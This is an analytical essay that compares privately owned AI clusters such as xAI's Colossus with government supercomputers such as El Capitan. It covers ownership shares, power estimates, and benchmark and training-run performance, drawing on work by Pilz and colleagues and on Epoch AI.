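Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why AI supercomputers outgrew traditional ones. Chips designed for AI, which have matrix units, improved faster than ordinary processors, and investment also grew faster. Government budgets for supercomputers rose slowly, while companies found commercial uses for AI, starting with products such as GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. Better models attracted users and investors, whose money paid for larger clusters.

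Investment seems to explain much more of the gap between the largest machines than chip design does. The private cluster Colossus 1 was 4.5 times as fast as El Capitan because it had about 4.5 times as many chips, and its H100s have almost the same 16-bit peak performance as El Capitan's chips. Chip design matters more in comparisons with Fugaku, which has no dedicated low-precision hardware, or with the newest AI clusters.

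Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government projects in the study, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus 1. This price gap exaggerates the difference in hardware, because national laboratories often negotiate lower prices. According to a trade report cited in the study, industry has historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip. Companies also tend to build many systems, because they need to serve users as well as train models, while governments usually build only a few.

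### Who owns the capacity

The study classed a system as private if a company owned it and public if a government or university did. A third category covered jointly owned systems and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Private owners held less than 40% of the dataset's 16-bit performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to 15%, and the third category made up the rest.

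Public capacity still grew in absolute terms. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset after publication, found that the combined performance of public systems grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and that of private systems by a factor of 2.7. These rates are almost the same as those for leading systems, though the totals cover many more machines.

In March 2025, about 75% of the dataset's performance was located in the United States and about 15% in China. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which used to be prominent in supercomputing, had only small shares.

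### What the dataset misses

The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was best for chips that many customers buy, at 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s and about 18% of AMD's MI300 chips. It was below 4% for Google's TPUs, which Google mostly uses in its own data centres. Among companies, coverage ranged from 43% of Meta's reported H100s to none of Apple's.

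Governments usually announce their machines, so most of the capacity missing from the dataset probably belongs to companies, and the true private share is likely higher than 80%. If the dataset included every public and joint system but only 15% of private capacity, the true private share would be about 96% in 2025. The 2019 share would also rise, from 40% to 82%, so companies may already have owned most AI capacity by 2019. The authors suggest that they may have underestimated the shift to private ownership, but that would follow only if their coverage of companies got worse over time. If coverage stayed constant, the ratio of private to public capacity still rose eightfold, whatever the true shares were.

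Using TOP500 entries adds to this imbalance. The list gives the number of accelerator cores in each machine, which the researchers converted into chips. The list was a reliable way to find government systems, but both it and the web searches would miss a machine that a company neither submitted nor publicised. The dataset therefore partly depends on the ranking, which makes companies look smaller.

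Missing large company clusters from 2019 or 2020 would make growth look too fast by lowering the starting point, while missing recent ones would make it look too slow. It seems clear that the dataset omits at least some of Google's recent capacity. Google's chips account for 2.3% of the dataset's performance, or about 25 exaflop/s, but Epoch AI later estimated that Google's Papillion site alone had the equivalent of about 79 exaflop/s in August 2024.

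The study also appears to have miscounted two government machines, Aurora and Fugaku. It credits 64,000 Intel Max 1550 chips, the number in Aurora, with 0.3% of total 16-bit performance. That implies about 50 teraflop/s per chip, roughly a ninth of the 458 that Aurora's users report. Correcting this would raise the public share in 2025 by about two percentage points and increase the estimated growth rate of leading public systems. It would also put Aurora ahead of Meta's cluster, which the study names as the leader in June 2024. Fugaku's processors are missing from the table of common chips, so the study seems to have left that machine out. Its absence lowers the public capacity counted in 2020, which makes later public growth look slightly too fast.

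All the performance figures are theoretical peaks, which overstate what some systems can do because they ignore weak networks and immature software. According to an assessment cited in the paper, AMD's MI300X is less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher peak. If larger clusters lose a greater share of their peak to communication and failures, usable performance has grown more slowly than 2.5 times a year.

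### Later versions and ownership in 2026

Epoch AI continued the dataset under the name GPU Clusters. For systems after 2024, it replaced the moving threshold with a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). It also created a new entry whenever an upgrade added more than 20% to a cluster's performance. Some planned systems turned out close to expectations. For example, Epoch AI listed a second phase of Colossus 2, due in 2026, with 550,000 chips and 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site's estimated capacity in November 2026 was 1.475 million.

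Epoch AI now labels the dataset as deprecated on its *GPU Clusters* page and refers readers to the AI Data Centers database. The page still gives coverage as 10–20% in March 2025, so the later additions did not solve the study's main problem of low coverage.

Epoch AI has since estimated ownership differently. It estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. This method can count owners that have not announced their clusters, but its inputs are still rough. For example, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue, then relies on analysts to divide that half among them.

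Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centre networks. Epoch AI's newsletter gave slightly lower figures, about two thirds and 60%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranked Google as the largest owner of AI computing capacity, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these were in TPUs, which Pilz and colleagues had mostly missed. Their whole dataset contained about a million H100-equivalents in March 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rented abroad.

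These estimates have no separate category for governments and universities. The hyperscalers and Chinese companies together account for about 76%. The other 24% covers all remaining owners, including xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so the public share must be well below 24%.

Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January, based on Epoch AI's sales data. At 16-bit precision, El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier together match about 89,000 H100s, which is less than 0.5% of 20 million and about 0.6% of 15 million.

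Ownership does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented capacity to the cloud company that supplies it, so most of the computing power behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models counts as Microsoft's, Oracle's, Amazon's or Google's. Hyperscalers also use their chips for advertising and search, and to serve other customers. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading AI developers.

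### Access for academic researchers

Pilz and colleagues argue that concentrating AI supercomputers in industry restricts academic researchers, who have contributed to AI's progress and scrutinized it independently. Researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive, so many work with smaller, less capable models. The paper cites an earlier finding by Besiroglu and colleagues that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also warn that governments know less about AI development as it moves into companies, and suggest requiring companies to report their largest systems.

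The cost of computing seems to be a bigger obstacle than not owning the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use. They can train leading models on rented chips because they can afford to rent very large numbers of them.

Universities are also falling behind the national laboratories. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 50 American research institutions and estimates that computing capacity was growing by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At 18% a year, capacity takes about four years to double. The industry figure is rough, because the survey quotes HPL scores for some company machines and peak AI performance for others.

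The largest university machine in the survey was Frontera in Texas, with 23.5 petaflop/s on HPL. (The Register's 2020 figure of 38 petaflop/s is close to its theoretical peak.) Texas A&M University was spending $45 million on a cluster of 760 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, which Shu and colleagues expected to be one of the most powerful AI machines at any North American university. It would have had fewer than half the 2,000 H100-equivalents needed to count as an AI supercomputer in the dataset in March 2025.

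## Electrical power: megawatts compared on one basis

Colossus 2, the largest private site, has about 20 times LineShine's power when the two are compared on the same basis. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had enough electrical capacity to supply its computers with about 1,246 megawatts, and the TOP500 lists 42.2 megawatts for LineShine. The ratio of these two figures is higher, at almost 30, because it compares Colossus 2's capacity with LineShine's average power.

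### What the published figures measure

TOP500 (2026) lists 42.2 megawatts for LineShine, 38.7 for Aurora, 29.7 for El Capitan and 24.6 for Frontier. It has no figure for Microsoft's Eagle. The list's efficiency figures lead to the same numbers. El Capitan, for example, reached 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL at 60.94 gigaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500:

- 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 60.94 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt = 29.7 million watts

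Pilz and colleagues point out that these figures are averages over the benchmark run. A machine's peak demand is higher, and its electrical supply must be able to meet it.

Power figures for private sites usually refer to capacity. Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2 is an estimate of the IT power available to the site's computers, although Epoch describes the site as "drawing" that amount. Average consumption at the sites in its database is typically 60–80% of capacity, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. Companies and utilities often quote larger numbers that include cooling or describe a campus as it will be when finished. The table shows how much the figure for Colossus 2 varies with the measure used.

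| Figure for Colossus 2 | Megawatts | Divided by LineShine's 42.2 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average IT draw, if 60–80% of capacity | 750–1,000 | 18–24 |
| IT capacity, November 2026 | 1,246 | 30 |
| Planned IT capacity, 2027 | 1,531 | 36 |
| Facility capacity, November 2026, at a PUE of 1.4 | 1,744 | 41 |

The planned figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The PUE of 1.4 is Epoch AI's default for this kind of owner, and the true value for Colossus 2 may differ.

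The first row is the most comparable to the TOP500's figure, since both are averages. The comparison still slightly favors LineShine, because its average comes from a run that kept the whole machine busy, while Colossus 2's includes idle time.

Announced capacity can be even further from what is running. In 2025, CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reported that Colossus 2 already had 200 megawatts live, with more than a gigawatt planned by the end of the quarter. The 200-megawatt figure was roughly right, but Epoch AI put the site's IT power at only 239 megawatts in January 2026, and it was not close to a gigawatt until June.

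### The formula, worked for Colossus 1

Owners had reported power figures for only 15% of the systems in the dataset of AI supercomputers built by Pilz and colleagues. For the rest, the researchers estimated peak facility power with a formula:

- Facility power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

Chip power here means thermal design power, the heat the cooling must be able to remove from a chip under sustained heavy load. The factor of 2.03 accounts for the other IT equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. The researchers derived it from Nvidia's specifications for a server with eight H100s. PUE then adds cooling and electrical losses. The researchers used a PUE of 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.22 for 2019.

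Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in early 2025, each rated at 700 watts:

- Chips alone: 700 W × 200,000 = 140 MW
- IT power: 140 MW × 2.03 = 284 MW
- Facility power: 284 MW × 1.10 = 313 MW

The paper rounds the private cluster's 313 megawatts to 300, about as much as 250,000 American households use on average. The 313 megawatts is the peak demand of the whole facility, while El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts is the average draw of the computer without its cooling. The first figure is more than ten times the second, but the ratio doesn't compare the two systems on the same basis.

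To convert TOP500 figures, the researchers looked at supercomputers for which they had both a peak and an average. The peak was 1.5 times the average on average, so they multiplied every TOP500 figure by 1.5 and then by the PUE. For El Capitan:

- 29.7 MW × 1.5 × 1.10 = 49 MW

On this basis, Colossus 1 needed 6.4 times as much power as El Capitan. The next table applies the same method to other machines, with a PUE of 1.10 for every machine, so the ratios are the same for IT power and facility power.

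| Machine | Average during HPL (MW) | Peak IT power (MW) | Peak facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | not listed | 20 | 23 |
| Frontier | 24.6 | 37 | 41 |
| El Capitan | 29.7 | 45 | 49 |
| Aurora | 38.7 | 58 | 64 |
| LineShine | 42.2 | 63 | 70 |
| Colossus 1, early 2025 | – | 284 | 313 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | – | 1,246 | 1,371 |

Eagle's figures come from the formula, using its 14,400 H100s. Colossus 2's IT power is Epoch AI's estimate.

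Colossus 2 has 19.7 times the peak IT power of LineShine and 28 times that of El Capitan. The ten highest-ranked TOP500 machines together peak at roughly 330 megawatts, a little over a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. Nine of them have listed power figures, which add up to 205 megawatts, or about 308 at peak. Eagle, which has no listed figure, accounts for the rest.

### How much the factors could be wrong

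The factor of 1.5 is the weakest part of the conversion. The paper gives the average but not how much the factor varied between machines, and a single factor is unlikely to suit both a GPU machine like El Capitan and a CPU machine like LineShine. HPL also keeps nearly all the processors busy, so a machine's average power during the run could be closer to its peak than the factor implies. Colossus 1 would have needed 8.0 times as much power as El Capitan if El Capitan's peak were 1.2 times its average, and 5.3 times as much if the factor were 1.8.

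The conversion may also count some cooling twice. Pilz and colleagues warn that owners do not report peak power in a standard way, and that only some include cooling. If the peaks used to calculate the 1.5 factor already included cooling, multiplying by the PUE adds it again. Without the PUE multiplication, El Capitan would need 45 megawatts and the ratio would be 7.0.

The factor of 2.03 came from one type of server, but the researchers applied it to every chip, which they consider a key limitation. The factor seems too high for at least two other designs. Summit had 27,648 V100s, which Nvidia rates at 300 watts each, so the formula would give 17 megawatts of IT power and 21 megawatts for the facility. The dataset lists Summit at 13 megawatts. SpaceX's S-1 lists 210 megawatts for Colossus 2's first 110,000 GB200s, whose chips are rated at about 1.2 kilowatts each. The formula would give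 268 megawatts before cooling, 28% more.

For the H100s in Colossus 1, the factor of 2.03 looks more reliable. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power in February 2025 at 278 megawatts, only 2% below the formula's result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI probably also multiplied the chip count by a fixed amount of power per chip. Its figure for the first 100,000 chips is 139 megawatts, exactly half the February total. Nobody has published a meter reading for the full cluster.

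Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the formula's estimates and reported power for the systems where they had both. The formula therefore separates large systems from small ones very well, but it could still be consistently off, because estimates that were all 30% too high would correlate just as strongly.

PUE adds more uncertainty. The figure of 1.10 is an average for AI data centres, which the researchers extrapolated from a study commissioned by the US government that put it at 1.14 in 2023. Cooling systems use the most power on the hottest days, so a peak PUE is more appropriate for estimating peak demand. Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 would raise the estimate for Colossus 1 to 398 megawatts. In separate work on the power demand of all AI chips, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover both IT equipment and cooling, which would put Colossus 1 at 350 megawatts.

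Combining these alternatives puts the ratio of Colossus 1's power to El Capitan's roughly between 4.6 and ten. The low end applies Epoch AI's smaller server overhead for Blackwell chips (1.74) to Colossus 1 and a factor of 1.8 to El Capitan. The high end applies a PUE of 1.4 to Colossus 1 and a factor of 1.2 to El Capitan.

The chip counts suggest that the true ratio may be in the lower half of this range. Colossus 1 had about 4.5 times as many chips as El Capitan, so a ratio of 6.4 would mean that Colossus 1 needed 1.56 kilowatts per chip and El Capitan 1.09. Some of that difference is probably real, because each of El Capitan's MI300As contains a CPU, while the H100s need separate ones. The rest could come from an error in either factor.

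### When private sites passed the listed machines

Private clusters passed the listed machines in 16-bit speed before they passed them in power. Pilz and colleagues put both Frontier and one of Meta's March 2024 clusters at about 40 megawatts, although the Meta cluster was more than 60% faster at 16 bits. Microsoft's Eagle needed about half as much power as Frontier. Colossus 1 was the first private cluster to clearly pass the listed machines in power. In September 2024, it had 139 megawatts of IT power for its first 100,000 chips, more than twice Aurora's peak and three times El Capitan's.

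Whole sites probably passed the supercomputers in power earlier. According to Epoch AI, Google's Papillion campus already had 79 megawatts of IT power in January 2023, about twice Frontier's peak, and Microsoft's Project Osmium, which OpenAI uses, had 95 megawatts by June 2023. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not reverse either comparison. But a site can contain several clusters, so these figures do not show when a single cluster first passed the supercomputers.

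Google's campus also shows why power is a poor measure of computing speed. Papillion had 237 megawatts in August 2024, far more than Colossus 1 had a month later, but only 80% of Colossus 1's estimated computing capacity. On the TOP500, Aurora used 30% more power than El Capitan during HPL but was 44% slower.

### Growth from 13 megawatts to more than 1,200

Summit needed 13 megawatts in January 2019, the most of any of the ten fastest AI supercomputers at the time. China's older Tianhe-2 needed 24 megawatts but was no longer among the ten fastest. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading systems and found that their power needs doubled every 13 months from then until early 2025. Comparing only Summit with Colossus 1 gives slower growth, by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

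The peak power of the TOP500's leading supercomputers grew much more slowly than that of private AI clusters. It rose by about a quarter each year, from Summit's 13 megawatts to LineShine's estimated 70.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a separate analysis of the largest single sites. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The table includes the six records Epoch AI used and two later ones.

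| Date | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Papillion, Google | 237 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1, xAI | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 398 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 |
| By early Nov 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| Late Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

With only six data points, the growth rate is uncertain. The statistical fit gives a 90% confidence interval for growth of 1.9 to 2.7 times a year, or a doubling time of 8 to 13 months. That interval does not allow for errors in the power estimates and dates. Epoch AI refitted the trend 10,000 times with random errors added to both, and 90% of the results fell between 1.5 and 2.9 times a year. For two of the six records, New Carlisle broke its own previous record, so the points are not fully independent.

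Extending the trend to the end of November gives about 1,400 megawatts, so Colossus 2 is now roughly a tenth below the trend. The gap is well within the error of the estimates, but Epoch AI's projections suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts in February 2027, which is close to the trend. The next three record holders, due in 2028, would each have about half the power that the trend predicts. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months from the present record. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since construction schedules change and it may not have found every large project.

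Private clusters are currently ahead of the older projections. Extending their trend from early 2025, Pilz and colleagues expected the leading system to need 600 megawatts in June 2026 and one gigawatt in June 2027. Calculated with their PUE of 1.10, Colossus 2's power had already passed one gigawatt in June 2026. They projected nine gigawatts for 2030, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and thought that a site of that size would face severe problems with permits and equipment. Companies might then spread training over several sites, which would make the power of the largest site a less useful measure.

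### Why power rises more slowly than computing capacity

According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for power. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt has improved 1.4-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar rate, 1.34-fold a year, for leading systems from 2019 to 2025. Almost all of that improvement came from new chips. Better cooling and power distribution contributed less than 5% a year, because PUE was already close to its minimum of 1.0.

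The move from Nvidia's H100 to its GB200 brought a typical gain in efficiency. Power per chip rose 1.7-fold, from 700 watts to about 1.2 kilowatts, but peak 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold, so the GB200 does about 1.5 times as much work per watt.

Energy efficiency improves by about a third each year, but companies have expanded their clusters' computing capacity much faster, so the clusters need more power. From 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the power needed per chip, including its share of the other equipment, grew by a factor of about 1.2. Multiplied together, these match the observed growth in power, which almost doubled each year.

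From Colossus 1 in February 2025 to Colossus 2 in November 2026, the record for computing capacity rose 7.4-fold, from 200,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, while IT power rose 4.5-fold, from 278 to 1,246 megawatts. Power per H100-equivalent fell from 1.39 kilowatts to 0.84. At Colossus 1's efficiency, Colossus 2 would need about 2,050 megawatts for the same computing capacity.

This also explains why the power gap between Colossus 2 and government machines is smaller than the speed gap. Colossus 2 has about 33 times El Capitan's peak 16-bit speed but 28 times its peak power. For Colossus 1, the power gap was larger than the speed gap, with an estimated 6.4 times the power and 4.5 times the speed.

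### On-site generation at Memphis

Capacity estimates show how much power a site could use, which may be more than it does use. The gas turbines in Memphis provide some independent evidence of actual use, because a company has little reason to install and fuel turbines long before it needs the electricity.

Colossus 1 began operating in mid-2024 with an 8-megawatt grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. The grid connection could run fewer than 6,000 H100s at 1.39 kilowatts each, even if none of its power went to cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 megawatts of IT power by 11 August. If all of those chips were running, the turbines must have supplied at least 27 megawatts.

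Three weeks later, with 100,000 chips, the site would have needed 139 megawatts. If the grid connection had not grown by then, each of a dozen turbines would have had to supply about 11 megawatts. xAI may therefore have installed some chips before it had enough power to run them all, so its announced count is not proof that 100,000 chips were working at full load in early September. In July 2025 the database page by Pilz and colleagues still described Colossus as relying on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power.

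Colossus 2 also depends on its own generators. Its documented grid supply of more than 100 megawatts and the 900 megawatts of turbines in Epoch AI's June estimate total roughly 1,000 megawatts. At full power, the computers alone would draw 1,246 megawatts, and cooling would add to that. Unless SpaceXAI has added generators since June, the site cannot run all its chips at full power at once.

Even if 1,000 megawatts were the total for the whole site, a PUE of 1.4 would leave about 710 megawatts for the computers, 11 times LineShine's estimated peak IT power.

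The turbines have also caused a dispute over permits. CRE Daily reported growing environmental concerns and a regulatory backlash, and wrote that xAI was sidestepping permitting rules by acquiring energy infrastructure nearby in Mississippi. A short newsletter item is weak evidence that xAI broke any rule, since building across a state line can be a lawful way to deal with a different regulator. But some of the site's generators may be in Mississippi under separate permits, so a power estimate based only on Tennessee's records could miss them.

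## Performance measured in benchmarks and training runs

Colossus 2's 33-fold lead over El Capitan is a ratio of theoretical peaks, and no published measurement of a private cluster comes close to confirming it directly. The fastest AI training runs with disclosed speeds sustained somewhere between 7 and 17 exaflop/s, while El Capitan reached 16.7 on a mixed-precision benchmark. But the training runs each used at most about 16,000 chips. One of the 110,000-chip clusters at Colossus 2 would match El Capitan's score at only 6% of its 16-bit peak.

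### What HPL demands of a network

HPL spreads its matrix over all the processors, so they must exchange data throughout the run. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Argonne's Aurora. The machine's best run solved 28,773,888 equations on 9,234 nodes, which takes about four hours and 20 minutes at 1.012 exaflop/s. The program processed the matrix in 74,932 steps of 384 columns each. In every step, some processors factorise the current strip of columns and send the result to the others. The nodes then swap rows, and the GPUs update the rest of the matrix by multiplying large blocks.

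The part of the matrix still to be solved shrinks with each step. The arithmetic in a step is proportional to the square of the remaining width, but the network traffic only to the width. When a tenth of the columns are left, the arithmetic per step has fallen to 1% of its starting value and the traffic to 10%. Multiplication took most of the time early in Aurora's run, but row swaps eventually took longer, and the machine's speed dropped at that point.

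These late steps contain little of the total work, because HPL finishes seven eighths of its operations by the time it is halfway through its steps. A slow network therefore lowers a machine's score only moderately. In the full run, each Aurora node worked at 79% of the speed of a single node running alone. Uneven workloads and the different problem size also caused some of the 21% loss.

HPL also tests reliability, because a fault in one part can end the whole job and a brief network delay at one node can hold up many others. According to Lockwood's *SC'25 recap* (2025), JUPITER's exaflop run lasted two hours and seven minutes and seems to have used all 5,884 of its nodes. He doubts that ordinary applications could repeat this, because a machine of that size rarely has every node working.

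### Scores on three benchmarks

El Capitan reached 64% of its Rpeak on HPL. The table gives this percentage for other machines, along with their HPL-MxP and HPCG scores, using TOP500's June 2026 figures. The same machines led all three rankings in November.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s, 64-bit) | Share of Rpeak | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s, mixed precision) | HPCG (petaflop/s, 64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
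| LineShine | 2.198 | 80% | 7.92 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 64% | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 66% | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 51% | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 82% | 7.92 | no result |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 82% | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | 0.135 | about 83% | 3.3 | 3.8 |

CHIE-4's share is calculated from the B200's 64-bit peak of 40 teraflop/s.

The shares of Rpeak are not strictly comparable because Rpeak does not always count the same hardware. El Capitan's Rpeak excludes its GPUs' matrix units, and its score would be about a third of those units' theoretical speed. Eagle's 66% is a share of a peak that includes matrix units. Aurora's Rpeak includes its CPUs, but Goto and colleagues deliberately used them only to coordinate the run and handle the narrow strips of columns, so its 51% partly reflects a design choice.

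HPL-MxP, which allows lower-precision arithmetic on the way to a 64-bit answer, puts less load on the network than HPL. On Aurora, storing each number in 16 bits instead of 64 allowed a matrix twice as wide and strips four times as wide. The program also skips the row swaps that slow down HPL.

LineShine's HPL score is more than twice JUPITER's, but the two tie on HPL-MxP. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is therefore the better one to compare with AI clusters.

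Even at low precision, theoretical peaks can exaggerate the difference between machines. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 2.9 times Frontier's, but its HPL-MxP score is 1.5 times as high. Frontier's score is 76% of its 16-bit peak, compared with 38% for El Capitan, 36% for CHIE-4 and about 22% for Aurora, based on Aurora's nominal peak of 53.5 exaflop/s.

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) depends on memory speed because its matrix is mostly zeros and processors do only a few operations on each number they fetch. Just over a quarter of TOP500 machines had an HPCG score in November 2025, according to HPCG (2025), and their order differed considerably from the main list. Fugaku, ninth on HPL in June 2026, was third on HPCG.

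SoftBank's AI cluster, CHIE-4, ranked 21st on HPL but eighth on TOP500's HPCG list, ahead of the Swiss machine Alps, which has more than three times CHIE-4's HPL score. Each of CHIE-4's B200 chips contributed 0.92 teraflop/s on HPCG, compared with 0.39 for each of El Capitan's chips. At that rate, about 24,000 B200s would match LineShine's leading HPCG score, though a larger machine would probably lose some speed per chip. Lockwood argues that Blackwell chips are good for science because memory speed, not arithmetic, limits most real applications. CHIE-4's result supports his argument, at least for programs that resemble HPCG.

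### ABCI 3.0's two places on one list

ABCI 3.0 is a machine with Nvidia H200s at AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In November 2025 it held both sixth and tenth place on the HPL-MxP list, because AIST had submitted two results, one using 16-bit arithmetic and the other 8-bit. According to Lockwood, Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's founders, acknowledged when he presented the list that the rules had never specified how to treat different levels of low precision.

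By June 2026 the organisers had listed both results in one row, at 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s, and ranked ABCI 3.0 eighth. The higher score is nearly double the lower one, as expected for a chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits. With only the lower score, the machine would have dropped out of the top ten. The published table does not give the precision used on the other machines, so their scores may not be fully comparable either.

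### Utilization in training runs

Model FLOP utilization is the AI equivalent of HPL efficiency. Engineers count the operations a model's mathematics requires, divide by the time taken, and compare the result with the chips' theoretical peak. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word that the model processes. Two produce the prediction, and four determine how to change the weight. The count leaves out repeated calculations and communication, so it measures useful work.

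Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 is still one of the best-documented large runs. Meta reported about 400 teraflop/s per GPU on 16,384 H100s, around 40% of their 16-bit peak. Utilization ranged from 38% to 43% across configurations. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, speed per GPU fell by only 7%, from 430 to about 400 teraflop/s.

In its account of its June 2026 benchmark results, Nvidia reports that its GB300 chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at 1,648 teraflop/s per GPU. The same hardware had reached 1,298 three months earlier, and Nvidia attributes the whole gain to software. Each GPU processed 6,338 tokens a second, or about 260 billion operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the rule of six operations per weight gives 222 billion, which is close enough to suggest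 that Nvidia's figure counts only useful arithmetic.

The GB300 reached 66% of its 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflop/s, but only 33% of its 8-bit peak. Nvidia did much of the work in 8 bits, so 33% is the more meaningful figure. The newer chips are far faster than Meta's H100s but, by that measure, reach a slightly smaller share of their theoretical speed.

### The largest MLPerf submissions

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing AI has to the TOP500's benchmark. It measures how quickly a system trains a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Participation is voluntary, but companies that stay off the TOP500 take part. Google (2026) published ten results from the November round, on both its own TPUs and Nvidia's chips.

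The table lists the largest runs for which Nvidia reported a time in 2026 and two smaller ones for comparison. 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the companies behind the two largest runs.

| Round | Model | System | Time to target (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | CoreWeave, 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | Microsoft Azure, 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 |
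| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 |

Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page describes an 8,192-GPU entry as its largest Blackwell submission up to June, so its Blackwell entries in 2025 were smaller. In November, Nvidia (2026) used 10,240 GB300s to set the round's fastest DeepSeek-V3 time. That is about 26,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2.

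These times cover only a short stretch of training, not the full training of a leading model. In 7.07 minutes, 8,192 GB200s could do less than 0.1% of the arithmetic in Meta's original training of Llama 3.1 405B, even at their theoretical peak. The benchmark is long enough to compare systems but gives little evidence of their reliability over weeks.

The DeepSeek-V3 times show roughly how much speed per chip falls as a system grows. CoreWeave had eight times as many GB300s as the 1,024-chip system but finished only four times as fast, for a scaling efficiency of about 50%. The two results come from different rounds, and later software probably helped the smaller system. Larger systems also process more text per step and usually need more text in total to reach the target, so slower hardware does not explain all of the loss. Nvidia reports more than 97% efficiency for its Rubin chips, but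 only when going from 256 GPUs to 1,024.

### One training run beside El Capitan

Meta's run can be converted to a sustained speed without assuming anything about scaling, because Meta measured the speed per GPU at full size:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 16,384 × 400 teraflop/s = 6.6 exaflop/s
- El Capitan on HPL-MxP: 16.7 exaflop/s

The training run sustained 39% of El Capitan's score. CoreWeave's system would reach 13.5 exaflop/s if each of its 8,192 GPUs ran at Nvidia's rate of 1,648 teraflop/s. Nvidia did not state how many GPUs it used to measure that rate, and if slower hardware caused the entire 50% scaling loss, the result would be nearer 7 exaflop/s. The 10,240-chip system would reach 16.9 exaflop/s only if it kept the full rate, so none of these runs clearly beats El Capitan.

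The two kinds of figure measure different work. HPL-MxP is one dense calculation that lasts a few hours and suits matrix hardware extremely well. Training continues for weeks and includes operations limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, so a training run on El Capitan would probably sustain less than 16.7 exaflop/s. El Capitan's benchmark run also used 97% of its cores, while Meta's training run used two thirds of the GPUs in one of the two clusters it had announced.

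Scientific programs often reach a much smaller share of peak than either test. Lockwood describes a tsunami model that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications. The best version reached 5.2% of theoretical peak on El Capitan's nodes. Another version reached 5.5% but took longer to finish, so a higher rate of arithmetic does not always mean more useful work.

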